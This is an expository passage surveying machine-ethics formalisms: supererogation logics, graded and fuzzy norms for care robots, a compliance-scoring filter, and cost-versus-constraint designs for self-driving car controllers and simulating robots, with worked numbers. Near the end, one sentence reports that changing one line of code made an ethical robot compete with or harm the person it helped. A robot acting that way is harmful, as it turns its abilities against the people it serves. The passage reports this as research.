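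- MAp, "the maximum involves p": p holds in the highest-ranked ones.
- INp, "p is indifferent": at every rank, some acceptable options include p and others don't.

He uses these to define "beyond the call of duty" as PEp ∧ MI¬p, which means that p is permissible but anyone who does only the minimum leaves it out. p is permissibly suboptimal if PEp ∧ MA¬p, which means that p is permissible but the best options leave it out.

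Here is the fire with four options. The scores are invented, and so is the decision that only walking on is unacceptable.

| Option | Invented score | Acceptable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 0 | no | forbidden |
| Phone and wait | 3 | yes | the minimum; permissibly suboptimal |
| Phone and wake the neighbours | 5 | yes | beyond the call; permissibly suboptimal |
| Phone and rescue the child | 9 | yes | beyond the call; the maximum |

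Phoning is part of all three acceptable options, so it is obligatory. Waking the neighbours and rescuing the child are permissible but not part of the minimum, so they are beyond the call of duty. Humming is indifferent, because she could hum or not in each of the three. Only the order of the scores matters, so every status would stay the same if the rescue scored 900 instead of 9.

The operators also separate "must" from "ought". McNamara reads "must" as what every acceptable option involves and "ought" as what the best ones involve, so the woman must phone and ought to go in. Some people would hesitate to say that she ought to risk her life, but the distinction works well for smaller matters. In the encyclopedia's example, you have to contact somebody on business, and the more personal the contact, the better. An email is the minimum, so a phone call is already more than duty requires.

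*Supererogation in deontic logic* (1997) gives axioms for three versions of this semantics and proves them complete, so everything the semantics makes valid has a proof. But one reviewer of *Doing well enough* (1996) objected that its definition of the supererogatory doesn't seem to capture the intuitive concept. The fire example shows one way it can fail. If the woman goes in, her coat will smell of smoke, and if she does only the minimum, it won't. A smoky coat is therefore permissible but absent when she does the minimum, so the definition counts it as "beyond the call of duty". A program that searched for admirable actions would need a way to identify which features of the rescue make it admirable.

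The logic also does not set the minimum acceptable option. Someone has to decide that phoning is enough, and for a robot that decision is the main point of dispute.

### Bringsjord's ethical hierarchy

Bringsjord addressed the same gap by asking whether robots could be more moral than humans. To answer this, he places the actions of both in an ethical hierarchy, called ℰℋ, that runs from the diabolical to moral perfection. The hierarchy draws on the ethics of Chisholm and Leibniz.

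Obligations, including legal ones, are in the middle of the hierarchy. Above them are two levels of supererogatory actions, which are good but not required. Bringsjord's examples range from wishing a salesperson a nice day after buying coffee to running into a burning building to save someone. Below obligations are suberogatory actions, which are bad but not forbidden and correspond to what Chisholm called offences. Bringsjord remarks that robots capable of suberogatory actions would probably be useful in espionage.

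Bringsjord thinks that concentrating on robots' legal obligations is sensible for now but inadequate. A robot that does only what the law requires will never do anything from the upper levels, so it cannot be more moral than a person who does. To surpass people, a robot would have to do good that nobody could demand of it. His laboratory has built a small demonstration in which a robot on a table sacrifices itself by diving into the path of a toy car to save a Bert doll from *Sesame Street*.

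Bringsjord also holds that the vast majority of today's deontic logics are "morally inexpressive" because they cannot express the grades above and below duty. McNamara's operators for going beyond the call of duty address part of this problem. But Bringsjord, following Chisholm and Leibniz, argues that a deontic logic is incomplete unless it bases its classification of actions on a formal account of intrinsic good and bad. In his hierarchy, God is the ultimate ground of that account. An engineer could adopt the grades without the theology, but would then need another reason for assigning an act to a particular grade.

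Bringsjord's treatment of rescues shows how hard this distinction is to draw. He puts a rescue by an imaginary robot on the first supererogatory level, for reasons to do with the robot's kind of consciousness, although he says the same act by a human would clearly belong on the second. An act's place in the hierarchy therefore depends on the agent as well as the act. If a robot gets less credit than a person for the same deed, doing more good deeds may not be enough to make it more moral. Bringsjord also acknowledges that the hierarchy doesn't account for the agent's intelligence.

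### A rescue without a hero

Scheutz and Arnold, in *Feats without Heroes* (2016), argue that engineers should ask what the best action is and stop asking what would make a robot virtuous or heroic. They describe four situations:

- A robot is repairing a road with a jackhammer when a girl runs in front of a car that can't stop in time.
- A care-home resident in agony asks a robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The doctor, who is away for two hours, has said that an early dose would do no harm but has not authorised one.
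- A severely depressed man asks his domestic robot to sit with him all night. The robot needs to recharge, and staying would damage its battery.
- A frail person falls onto a subway track two minutes before a train is due, and a robot that is accompanying somebody else could jump down.

A road worker who threw herself in front of the car would be a hero, though her family might wish she hadn't. The robot has no family, no fear of death and perhaps no personal stake in surviving. It could even remove a limb to use as a tool. Scheutz and Arnold therefore ask whether a robot can go "above and beyond" at all, or should simply use every means it has.

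In McNamara's terms, the question is whether a robot's minimum should be the same as its maximum. If saving the girl is the road-repair robot's only acceptable option, the rescue is obligatory, and the robot can do nothing further that would be admirable. This is a better basis for design than Bringsjord's, because the girl's need is the same whatever the robot is made of. But a robot's sacrifice can still deprive other people of its help. The robot that ruins its battery tonight may be no use to the depressed man tomorrow, and the robot that jumps onto the track leaves behind the user it was supposed to get home safely.

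Giving the painkiller might be kind, but the robot's instructions forbid it, so in McNamara's logic it can't be beyond the call of duty. Scheutz and Arnold want a robot to be able to weigh such norms against each other. They write a norm as a context that makes an action or state obligatory, permitted, not obligatory or not permitted. A robot may then be obliged to bring about a state, such as relief from agony, but forbidden to take some of the actions that would achieve it. They suggest that relieving the resident could outweigh the rule about the doctor's consent, but they leave the choice and order of the norms to wider policy debate.

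They call Bringsjord's hierarchy "highly suggestive and helpful" for separating human heroism from the norms robots should follow. But they object that a purely deontic approach can't adapt to situations like these four, and they lean towards combining principles with machine learning. They also worry that bystanders might be so awed by a robot's feats that they defer to it, or might try to copy it, so the subway robot may have to discourage people from following it onto the track.

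### Attaching a number to a norm

Rankings such as McNamara's show which option is better but not by how much. In *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, Dellunde and Godo (2008) add numbers between 0 and 1 to standard deontic logic. They grade the whole norm by putting another operator in front of it, so Op itself is still either true or false. They mainly interpret the degree of NOp as the norm's priority, while the degree of POp is the norm's probability (P here does not mean permission). The formula r → NOp means that the degree of NOp is at least r.

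The two operators combine differently. Two norms taken together have the lower of their two priorities, whereas probabilities follow the usual rules of addition. Priorities are ordinal, so a norm with priority 0.8 ranks above one with priority 0.4 but is not twice as important.

Dellunde and Godo's example is a company with two rules. Premium customers must get a discount, and customers who place special orders must not. John is a premium customer with a special order, so standard deontic logic derives a contradiction. Suppose we give the discount rule a priority of 0.4 and the special-order rule 0.7 (Dellunde and Godo require only that the second is higher). The calculation then runs as follows:

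1. "John must get a discount" has degree 0.4.
2. "John must not get a discount" has degree 0.7.
3. The contradiction between them has the lower degree, 0.4.
4. The program accepts only conclusions with a degree above 0.4, so John gets no discount.

The method settles the conflict without letting the contradiction spread, but its cut-off applies to every norm in the program. If the company also had a rule that staff must greet customers, with a priority of 0.3, John's order would suspend that rule too, even though greeting customers has nothing to do with discounts.

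### Curtains, clothes and distress

Some rules need numbers because their words are vague. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, take up a rule that Townsend and colleagues wrote for a care robot. When a patient asks the robot to open the curtains, it should do so unless she is undressed, but if she is highly distressed it should open them anyway. Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless", which logicians interpret in conflicting ways, with an explicit order:

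- If she is dressed, open the curtains.
- Otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, leave them closed.
- Otherwise, open them.

"Dressed" and "highly distressed" have no sharp boundaries. Fuzzy logic lets a statement about such terms be partly true. A membership function assigns each case a number from 0 to 1 for how well a description fits it. In the function that Assadi and Inverardi use for "young", everyone up to 25 gets 1, and an older person of age x gets 1/(1 + ((x − 25)/5)²). A 30-year-old is young to degree 0.5, and a 40-year-old to degree 0.1.

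The patient herself chooses how much each type of clothing counts. In the example, a top counts as 0.4, trousers or a skirt as 0.5, a dress as 1, nightwear as 0.8, jewellery and other accessories as 0, and items such as socks and hats as 0.1. Her threshold for being dressed is 0.8. The robot takes the highest number in each category and adds these together, so a second pair of socks makes no difference. A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so she is dressed. In a variant where a sock counts as 0.12 and a hat as 0.11, the two add up to 0.23, so a patient wearing only these is undressed.

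The published procedure contains a slip. The formula adds up the values for the categories, but the algorithm adds each distinct value only once. If a patient gave tops and trousers 0.5 each, she would count as dressed under the formula, with a total of 1.0, but undressed under the algorithm, with a total of 0.5.

The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It classifies age as young, middle-aged or old, and the other three as low, medium or high. A value usually belongs partly to two neighbouring classes. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate from 90 to 153 is medium and one above 180 is high. If membership in the high class rises in a straight line between 153 and 180, a heart rate of 170 is high to degree 17/27, or about 0.63, and medium to degree 0.37.

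Fuzzy rules then combine the readings. One of them is that if the patient is old and her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are all high, her distress is high. The weight wᵢ of a rule is the lowest of its four membership degrees, and each rule points to a distress level Dᵢ of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). The final figure is their weighted average:

D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the case study, the patient is undressed and D* is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for high distress at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. They don't show the arithmetic, but they say the figure lies where medium and high distress overlap. If only the medium and high rules contribute, the medium rules must have 55% of the weight and the high rules 45%, because 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi say that high distress dominates above 0.6, but by their formula the two have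 equal weight at 0.65, and with the threshold there the robot would keep the curtains closed.

The measurements are a bigger problem. A heart rate of 90 to 153 is the usual target for a 40-year-old during exercise, so a patient lying in bed with a rate of 150 would count as medium. Fever and high blood pressure are also poor signs of distress. A calm patient with flu could score highly, and the robot would then expose her to the street.

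Assadi and Inverardi call their numbers possibilities and argue that these suit ethics better than probabilities. They note that in winter a patient is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress would make her fully dressed. That is a good reason not to use probabilities for clothing, but "possibility" is a misleading name for a number that measures how dressed she is. The verdict has no degrees, since the curtains either open or stay closed.

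### A score for conscience

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, go further and score compliance itself. They give each norm i a function φᵢ that is zero or positive when the agent complies and negative when it doesn't. The further below zero it falls, the worse the breach. Each norm also has a weight αᵢ for its importance. From these they build two totals:

- The conscience score: Γ = Σ αᵢφᵢ
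- The deviation: Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

Suppose a care robot delivers tablets well ahead of schedule, which scores +5 for punctuality, and reads a patient's diary, which scores −2 for privacy. With weights of 1, the conscience score is 3, which looks good because the punctuality surplus outweighs the privacy breach. The deviation is 2 because it counts only breaches. Batzorig and colleagues treat a high conscience score as a sign of acceptable behaviour, which this example contradicts, but they sensibly use the deviation to correct the agent.

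The correction filters the usual controller's actions before they reach the agent's motors. If the controller proposes u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimises (u − u₀)² + ηΨ. The squared term keeps the agent close to its original plan, and η sets how strongly breaches count. Batzorig and colleagues say the filter changes the action only as much as necessary to make it acceptable.

The filter may slow the robot too little to meet the speed limit. Suppose the robot's controller outputs a speed of 1 metre per second on a ward where the limit is 0.6. Above the limit, the filter minimises (u − 1)² + η(u − 0.6), where u is the filtered speed and η is the weight on the penalty for speeding. The minimum is at u = 1 − η/2. If η is 0.4, the robot slows to 0.8, which is still above the limit. It stays within the limit only if η is at least 0.8.

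They also add up an agent's deviations over time and call the total mechanical guilt. Later breaches can be discounted, which is common in planning but strange in a record of wrongdoing. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a breach at step 100 counts about 0.6% as much as the same breach at the start.

Batzorig and colleagues' main test put four agents in a shared space, each heading for its own goal, over 200 runs. Without the filter, agents were too close together in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that used only each agent's individual norms reduced this only slightly, to 17.9%. Adding norms about the distance between pairs of agents cut the figure to 3.1%, and a further penalty for deadlock cut it to 2.4%. Completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The result supports the point that agents can each behave well and still cause problems together. However, the norms in the test were easy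 to measure. The researchers assume that someone can also supply a φ for fairness or privacy, though they acknowledge that in practice such norms may be implicit or contested.

### What the numbers measure

Suppose a care robot's log contains the figure 0.7 next to "medicine on time". The figure could express the importance of the norm (how much punctuality matters compared with privacy), the degree of compliance (how close to schedule the tablet arrived), or uncertainty about the facts (a 70% chance that the tablet arrived on time, because the robot's clock is unreliable). The right response depends on the meaning, since the robot should check the clock if the figure expresses uncertainty but tell the nurse if it records that the tablet was late.

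Some systems measure how well an agent meets requirements, but not how admirable its actions are. The violation metrics in rulebooks for self-driving cars measure how badly a car breaks a rule, and the Andersons' duty scores measure compliance with duties. Problems arise when a program uses a measure of compliance as a measure of admirability, or the reverse.

Dellunde and Godo make this mistake in their second example. A man with a disability is choosing between supermarkets A and B. Both must have an accessible entrance, and at both it is forbidden to park in spaces reserved for disabled people. He wants to know where people are more likely to obey these norms, and goes to B if

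PO(AccA ∧ ¬ParkA) → PO(AccB ∧ ¬ParkB)

is fully true, which means that the right-hand side is at least as probable as the left. But PO(…) is the probability that the obligation exists, not the probability that anyone fulfils it. Suppose the law certainly applies to both supermarkets, but the chance of finding a usable entrance and a free space is 90% at A and 20% at B. Both sides of the formula are then 1, so it is fully true and sends him to B. He needs to compare P(AccA ∧ ¬ParkA) with P(AccB ∧ ¬ParkB), and the logic doesn't allow him to write either, because P can apply only to statements about obligations.

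Batzorig and colleagues mix severity with uncertainty. When a classifier is uncertain whether an act is acceptable, they add a penalty ρΩ to the deviation, where Ω is 1 minus the probability of the more likely answer. If the classifier assigns a 70% probability that opening the curtains is acceptable, and the same probability that a certain tablet is safe for the patient, Ω is 0.3 in both cases. The penalty is therefore the same, although wrongly opening the curtains would embarrass the patient and giving her the wrong tablet might kill her. If the probability that the tablet is unacceptable rises to 99%, Ω falls to 0.01. Unless the deviation separately reflects the danger, the robot then has less reason to hold back than when the classifier was uncertain.

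They also offer a version of Ω based on the variance of the deviation, which does grow with the size of the possible harm. A simpler remedy is to multiply the probability of each breach by its severity. If the embarrassment has a severity of 1 and the poisoning 1,000, a 30% risk gives 0.3 for the embarrassment and 300 for the poisoning. The figure also rises, rather than falls, as the harm becomes more certain.

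## How does a controller express duties and consequences?

A self-driving car's controller is the software that decides how far to turn the wheels and how hard to brake. A number for the severity of a breach affects the car's behaviour only if the controller uses it to make these decisions. Human drivers make small ethical choices all the time, such as how much room to give a cyclist, and a car's programmers have to make these choices in advance. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, expects automated vehicles to crash occasionally, so the programmers also have to decide what a car should do when it can't avoid hitting something.

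### The control loop

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled, which here is the car. The controller's inputs to the car are steering, throttle, brakes and gear. It calculates most of each input beforehand from its goals and a model of the car (feedforward control), then measures what the car does and corrects the error (feedback control). For example, if a bend needs 5 degrees of steering, feedforward supplies them, and if a side wind pushes the car off its path, feedback adds a little more.

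Optimal control, which engineers first developed for rockets, states the goals as a cost function. Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, use it to connect control theory with ethics. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a car that has to follow a path:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The controller predicts the car's position at N moments in the near future. The error e(i) is the distance between the car and the desired path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The formula penalizes being off the path and moving the steering wheel, and the weights C₁ and C₂ set how heavily it penalizes each.

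Suppose the car is a metre off its path and can return in two ways (all the numbers are invented). The gentle way leaves errors of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 metres and changes the steering by 2 degrees in total. The sharp way leaves errors of 1, 0.3 and 0 metres and changes the steering by 6 degrees. With C₁ = 10 and C₂ = 1, the weighted total is 18.9 + 2 = 20.9 for the gentle way and 10.9 + 6 = 16.9 for the sharp way. The controller picks the lower total, so the car turns sharply. If the programmer raises C₂ to 3, the totals become 24.9 and 28.9, and the car turns gently.

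In model predictive control, the car carries out only the first step of the optimal plan. It then takes new measurements and optimises again, typically many times a second.

### Consequences as costs, duties as constraints

Gerdes and Thornton match each part of this method to a moral theory. Minimising a cost function corresponds to consequentialism, because the controller judges each plan by its predicted results. It makes this judgement afresh in every situation, so the closest match is act consequentialism.

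A constraint corresponds to a duty. The controller discards any plan that breaks a constraint, however well the plan scores otherwise. Engineers already use constraints for physical limits, such as a car's braking power, and they can use the same mathematics to keep the car from hitting pedestrians or crossing a double yellow line.

The weights express something like character. Virtues here amount to preferences, as in Bench-Capon's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. For example, an automated taxi could give a high weight to its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an automated ambulance could keep a wider distance from pedestrians in the spirit of "do no harm".

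Duties correspond only loosely to constraints, and consequences to costs, because a cost or a constraint can represent anything. A programmer can assign a cost to breaking a promise, although people usually think of keeping promises as a duty, or limit the expected number of injuries, which is a consequence. Engineers can still use the mapping to ask, for every norm, whether anything else should ever be able to outweigh it.

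### What goes wrong with costs alone

Harm is the obvious thing to minimise. Gerdes and Thornton consider a car that estimates the harm to everyone on the road, from vehicle damage to deaths, and takes the path with the lowest total. Such a car might injure its own passenger to spare other people, and its owner would probably object. But a car that counted only harm to its occupants would be dangerous to everyone else. Hitting a pedestrian generally hurts the occupants less than hitting another car, so minimising harm to the occupants could steer the car towards pedestrians.

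Goodall devised a case in which even minimizing harm impartially has a bad result. A car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. The car hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. If all cars did this, wearing a helmet would make a rider a target, and fewer people would wear one. Gerdes and Thornton extend the example to cars that aim for the vehicles with the best crash protection, which would remove the benefit of buying a safer car.

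In both cases the cost function may be accurate about the immediate crash, but it leaves out how people will behave once they know what such cars do. A programmer could program the car to ignore helmets, but that rule restricts which facts the car may use, and no calculation about a single crash would lead to it.

A harm-minimising car also needs information it doesn't have. Its laser scanner returns a cloud of points, and its software sometimes misclassifies what they represent. It may be unable to detect which way a cyclist is facing or how a pedestrian is standing, both of which affect the injury. Gerdes and Thornton doubt the value of detailed calculations of accident outcomes when the objects themselves are uncertain.

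*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes one attempt to fill this gap, a steering system that uses models and fuzzy logic to estimate the outcome of an imminent collision and can select the path with the lowest cost to society. The researchers varied the car's speed and the numbers of pedestrians and occupants in simulation, and found the utilitarian version promising. But they chose these values themselves, whereas a car on the road would have to work them out from its sensors in a fraction of a second.

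The last difficulty is that a controller can overreact to noise when one penalty is far larger than the others. A programmer who wants avoiding collisions to matter more than smooth steering might make the penalty for a collision a million times the penalty for one degree of steering. Suppose that sensor noise then makes the estimated risk of a collision fluctuate between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100,000. Each fluctuation changes the expected penalty by the equivalent of ten degrees of steering, so the car may swerve in response to noise alone. Engineers call such a problem poorly conditioned. Gerdes and Thornton warn that it can produce rapidly changing inputs or extreme actions, and they compare it to Pascal's wager, in which the huge penalty for wrongly disbelieving in God outweighs every other consideration.

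### When no plan satisfies every constraint

If avoiding collisions is a constraint, the designer doesn't have to assign numerical weights to hitting a pedestrian and steering sharply. As long as the car perceives its surroundings correctly and some plan avoids a collision, it will choose such a plan.

Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A cyclist falls 20 metres ahead and blocks the lane. There is a double yellow line on the left and a wall on the right. If the controller has hard constraints against hitting the cyclist, crossing the line and hitting the wall, no combination of steering and braking satisfies them all. The problem is mathematically infeasible, which is how Gerdes and Thornton understand a moral dilemma. The solver returns no solution,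 so the car has no instruction, not even to brake as hard as it can.

Each added constraint makes such a conflict more likely. Most of these conflicts are much milder than a trolley problem. Here, for example, the car could save the cyclist by driving over road markings.

The usual remedy is a slack variable, s, which measures how far the car breaks a constraint. "Distance over the line ≤ 0" becomes "distance over the line ≤ s", where s is zero or more, and the controller adds a penalty W × s to its cost function. This turns the hard constraint into a soft one. In the cyclist's case, we could set the penalty at 100 for each metre over the line and 10,000 for each metre per second of speed at impact (these numbers are also invented). If the car stays in its lane and brakes, it hits the cyclist at about 8.9 metres per second, which gives a penalty of about 89,000. If the other lane is clear,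 swinging 1.5 metres over the line gives a penalty of only 150, so the car crosses the line.

The penalties assigned to violations determine this decision, so the controller is again taking consequences into account. Gerdes and Thornton call this a hybrid framework, because the car follows rules until it reaches a dilemma and then weighs the violations against each other. They describe a soft constraint as one that normally holds and is replaced by a very high penalty only when the problem becomes infeasible.

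The solver breaks a soft constraint whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, even if the original problem had a solution that satisfied every constraint. A soft constraint therefore behaves like a duty in ordinary driving only if its penalty exceeds anything the car could gain by breaking it. The speed filter in *Mechanical Conscience* has the same weakness.

### Three rules about collisions

Gerdes and Thornton then ask which constraints a car should have and in what order. They start from Asimov's laws of robotics, which put the protection of human life first. But the First Law requires a robot to know what will harm people, which raises the information problem again. They replace harm with collisions:

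1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break rule 1.
3. It should not hit anything else, unless avoiding this would break rule 1 or 2.

To apply these rules, a car only has to sort objects into three classes, which the sensors of 2016 could already do, though imperfectly. Unlike Asimov's robots, the car also has no duty to intervene in an accident that doesn't involve it.

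Because these rules are so simple, following them sometimes causes the greater harm. Gerdes and Thornton admit that a minor injury to a pedestrian might harm society less than serious property damage. A harder case is a car that can either brush against a cyclist at walking pace or swerve into a head-on crash with a full minibus. Under the rules, the car would hit the minibus. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept some poor outcomes in exchange for clear priorities, because automated cars should very rarely collide with anything.

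They implement the order by giving more important rules higher penalties. This can recreate the numerical problem that led them to use constraints, because rule 1 reliably outranks rule 2 only if its penalty is far larger. Ranking the rules in a strict order avoids the need for such penalties.

Asimov's Second Law tells robots to obey people unless this would break the First. Weights can't settle whether the person or the machine should have the final say, but one of them must have it. Every automated vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton know of has a "big red button" that returns control to the driver, which puts human orders before the protection of life. If the car predicts a crash, a driver who has been reading may take over too late to prevent it, but the driver may also have understood something that the car's sensors missed. Aircraft manufacturers have built some systems that give the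 person the final say and others that give it to the machine.

### A blocked lane

Most conflicts between a car's rules will be less dramatic. In Gerdes and Thornton's main example, an obstacle blocks a car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder on the right. The car can brake to a stop, cross into the oncoming lane or use the shoulder.

If both edges of the lane are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there. It has kept every rule, but its passengers are stuck and it adds to the obstruction for the traffic behind. Soft constraints also let the car go round the obstacle by crossing either edge. The table uses invented costs of 50 for the delay if the car stops and 10 for the steering and detour if it goes round, plus a penalty for whichever edge it crosses.

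| Situation | Penalties (line, shoulder) | Stop | Cross the line | Use the shoulder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | none; crossing is impossible | 50 | – | – | stop |
| Passing zone | 5, 20 | 50 | 15 | 30 | cross the line |
| No-passing zone | 100, 20 | 50 | 110 | 30 | use the shoulder |
| No-passing zone, poor shoulder | 100, 60 | 50 | 110 | 70 | stop |

If the penalty for using the shoulder is 20, the car crosses the line when the penalty for doing so is below 20 and uses the shoulder when it is above 20. The cost of delay matters just as much. In the last row, raising it from 50 to either 80 or 120 would send the car onto the poor shoulder, because 70 would then be the lowest cost.

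In all four rows, the car could have stopped without breaking any rule, so the problem is feasible. When the car leaves its lane, it does so because the controller assigns a high cost to waiting. By Gerdes and Thornton's own description, a soft constraint should not give way for that reason, so the lane limits in their example are ordinary terms in the cost function.

Gerdes and Thornton keep the constraint against hitting other vehicles, so the car crosses the line only when there is no oncoming traffic. But that constraint can't protect anyone the sensors haven't detected. On a blind bend, the car might start to pass before an oncoming car comes into view, so Gerdes and Thornton want the penalty for crossing to stay high in such places, however much the passengers want to get moving.

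The penalty can also affect how far the car crosses the line. Suppose the car must go at least 0.5 metres over the line to clear the obstacle and would ideally go 1.5 metres over to pass it comfortably. If the penalty for discomfort is 10(1.5 − s)², where s is the distance over the line in metres, and the penalty for crossing is a for each metre, the total is lowest at s = 1.5 − a/20. With a crossing penalty of 2 per metre, the car goes 1.4 metres over the line, and with a penalty of 16 it goes only 0.7 metres over. A programmer who sets a higher crossing penalty therefore makes the car pass closer to the obstacle.

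### Should traffic law be a constraint or a cost?

Gerdes and Thornton argue that people treat traffic laws as costs, even though the laws seem like natural constraints. Drivers roll through four-way stops, slightly exceed speed limits and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked van, balancing the time they save against the chance and price of a ticket. Google's self-driving cars at first had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for the other cars to stop completely. Google later programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this was safer.

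Gerdes and Thornton infer that cars which share the road with people may need to drive as people do, treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs. Otherwise they would slow traffic and the public might reject them. This is a good argument about public acceptance, but it doesn't establish that speeding is right. Many people break a rule when it suits them, but that is weak evidence that it is acceptable for a manufacturer to build the same habit into every car it sells.

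Gerdes later took a stricter position, after working with Ford, whose policy is to always follow the law. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he said that a car should break traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision, and that other drivers' speeding gives it no legal basis to speed. His team had studied the traffic code, court decisions and jury instructions, and concluded that the law already tolerates exceptions made to avoid collisions. For example, a car may cross an empty oncoming lane to avoid a cyclist. But the car in the blocked lane can avoid a collision by stopping, so on this view it has to wait unless local law lets drivers pass an obstruction.

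The interview also conflicts with the three collision rules. Suppose a cyclist runs a red light and the car can miss her only by swerving into another car. Under the 2016 rules, the car should swerve, because avoiding cyclists takes priority over avoiding vehicles. In 2023, Gerdes asked why it would be acceptable to hit a driver who was obeying the law. He wants the car to do everything it physically can to avoid the person who caused the conflict, without involving anyone else.

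In a controller, this would mean keeping hard constraints for bystanders and a soft one for the person at fault. The car would no longer have to compare injuries, which Gerdes calls practically impossible in the time available, but it would have to judge who is at fault, which can be just as hard. A cyclist who veers into the car's path may be careless or may be avoiding a pothole, and a small child who runs into the road is hardly to blame.

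### Tests on a real car

The Stanford team tried these ideas on a test car. A reporter for Carrier Management (2015) rode in it towards a mock road crew made of sawhorses and traffic cones, next to a double yellow line. The car veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones. The reporter saw this as a compromise between obeying the law and sparing the crew. A controller may compromise in this way when breaking the law and endangering the crew both carry penalties.

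Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested a model predictive steering controller on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. She varied how the controller treated the objectives of following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. The team describes the results in Tech Briefs' *Researchers Teach Human Ethics to Autonomous Cars*. If the line is a strict constraint, the car stops. If the controller minimises how far the car crosses the line, the car passes so close to the obstacle that its passengers are uncomfortable. If the controller gives the obstacle more room, the car has to enter the oncoming lane. New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* notes that stopping has its own risks if the obstacle is only a stray cardboard box.

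These tests show that a moving car can carry out the different choices in real time, but not which choice the programmer should prefer. Thornton looked for a more systematic way to decide. She used several rounds of value sensitive design, a method that turns the values of the people a technology affects into engineering requirements. Her example was a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

The car can't observe whether somebody standing at the kerb means to cross. A constraint against hitting anyone who might step out would make it stop for every person on the pavement. Thornton instead modelled the crossing as a partially observable Markov decision process, which represents a series of decisions by an agent that can't see everything relevant and acts on probabilities. The car estimates whether the pedestrian will cross and adjusts its acceleration based on that estimate. Thornton computed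 the best policy in advance with dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. She went through two rounds of design and tested the speed controllers in a vehicle on a closed course.

### Robots that simulate what happens next

The obstacle in the blocked lane does not move, so the controller only has to predict the car's own motion. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that also predicts what another agent will do. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) imagine a robot and a human both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its possible actions and scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

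| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | the human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous for the human. In the table, it goes right and blocks the human's way.

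This rule gives human safety strict priority, unlike a weighted sum. If the robot added the two danger scores, multiplying its own by w, the total would be 4w + 4 for the collision and 10 for standing still. With w above 1.5, the robot would stand by while the human fell in. Under the actual rule, it never stands by, but it would also drive into the hole itself to reduce the human's danger from 4 to 3.

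Winfield and colleagues tested the method with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A used the simulator. Robot H, which played the human, could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, a virtual square with 60-centimetre sides. Every half second, A's software simulated about 30 possible destinations, each for 10 seconds into the future. The software ran on a nearby laptop because the robot's computer was too weak, and a camera system tracked the robots' positions.

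On its own, A reached its goal and avoided the hole every time. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its route, drove in front of H and made it turn away, then continued to its goal. H's program always turned it away from obstacles, which made the task easier. A person might walk round A and carry on towards the hole.

The researchers then added a second "human", H2, as far from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two 16 times and both 3 times. It saved neither in the other 14 runs (42%), although it had enough time to save one. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, found the reason in the videos. A would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other almost immediately and turn round, and this dithering used up the time it needed. A's successes depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time. Its simulation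 therefore sometimes detected one danger first, and A reached that robot before the balance between the two dangers changed.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought ethicists should decide it. This is reasonable for the question of whom to save, but dithering is a separate fault. Engineers can fix it themselves, since few ethicists would object to saving one at random if the alternative is saving neither. A made a new choice every half second, and its controller kept no memory of its earlier choices. A small penalty for changing targets, like the one for changing the steering angle in Gerdes and Thornton's formula, would have kept A moving toward one of the robots without ranking either above the other.

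In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper considers the robot ethical in a limited sense, because it attends to consequences and any plausible moral theory gives them some importance. Winfield considers it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification, although it can't justify its decisions afterwards. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code in a similar robot. It then used the same predictions to compete with the person it had been helping, or to make her lose.

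### Trust, severity and other people's reasons

Németh (2023) objects to designing cars around trolley problems, because a car can take countless paths and other road users react to what it does. In *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, he bases a model predictive controller on principles of Protestant ethics, aiming for clear rules and predictable motion. Predictability is useful because a pedestrian can't plan around a car whose choice flips with a small change in cost. The controller, which he tested in simulation, sets steering angle and speed together. Németh also insists that people choose the ethical concept, and that the controller only makes the car's movements conform to it.

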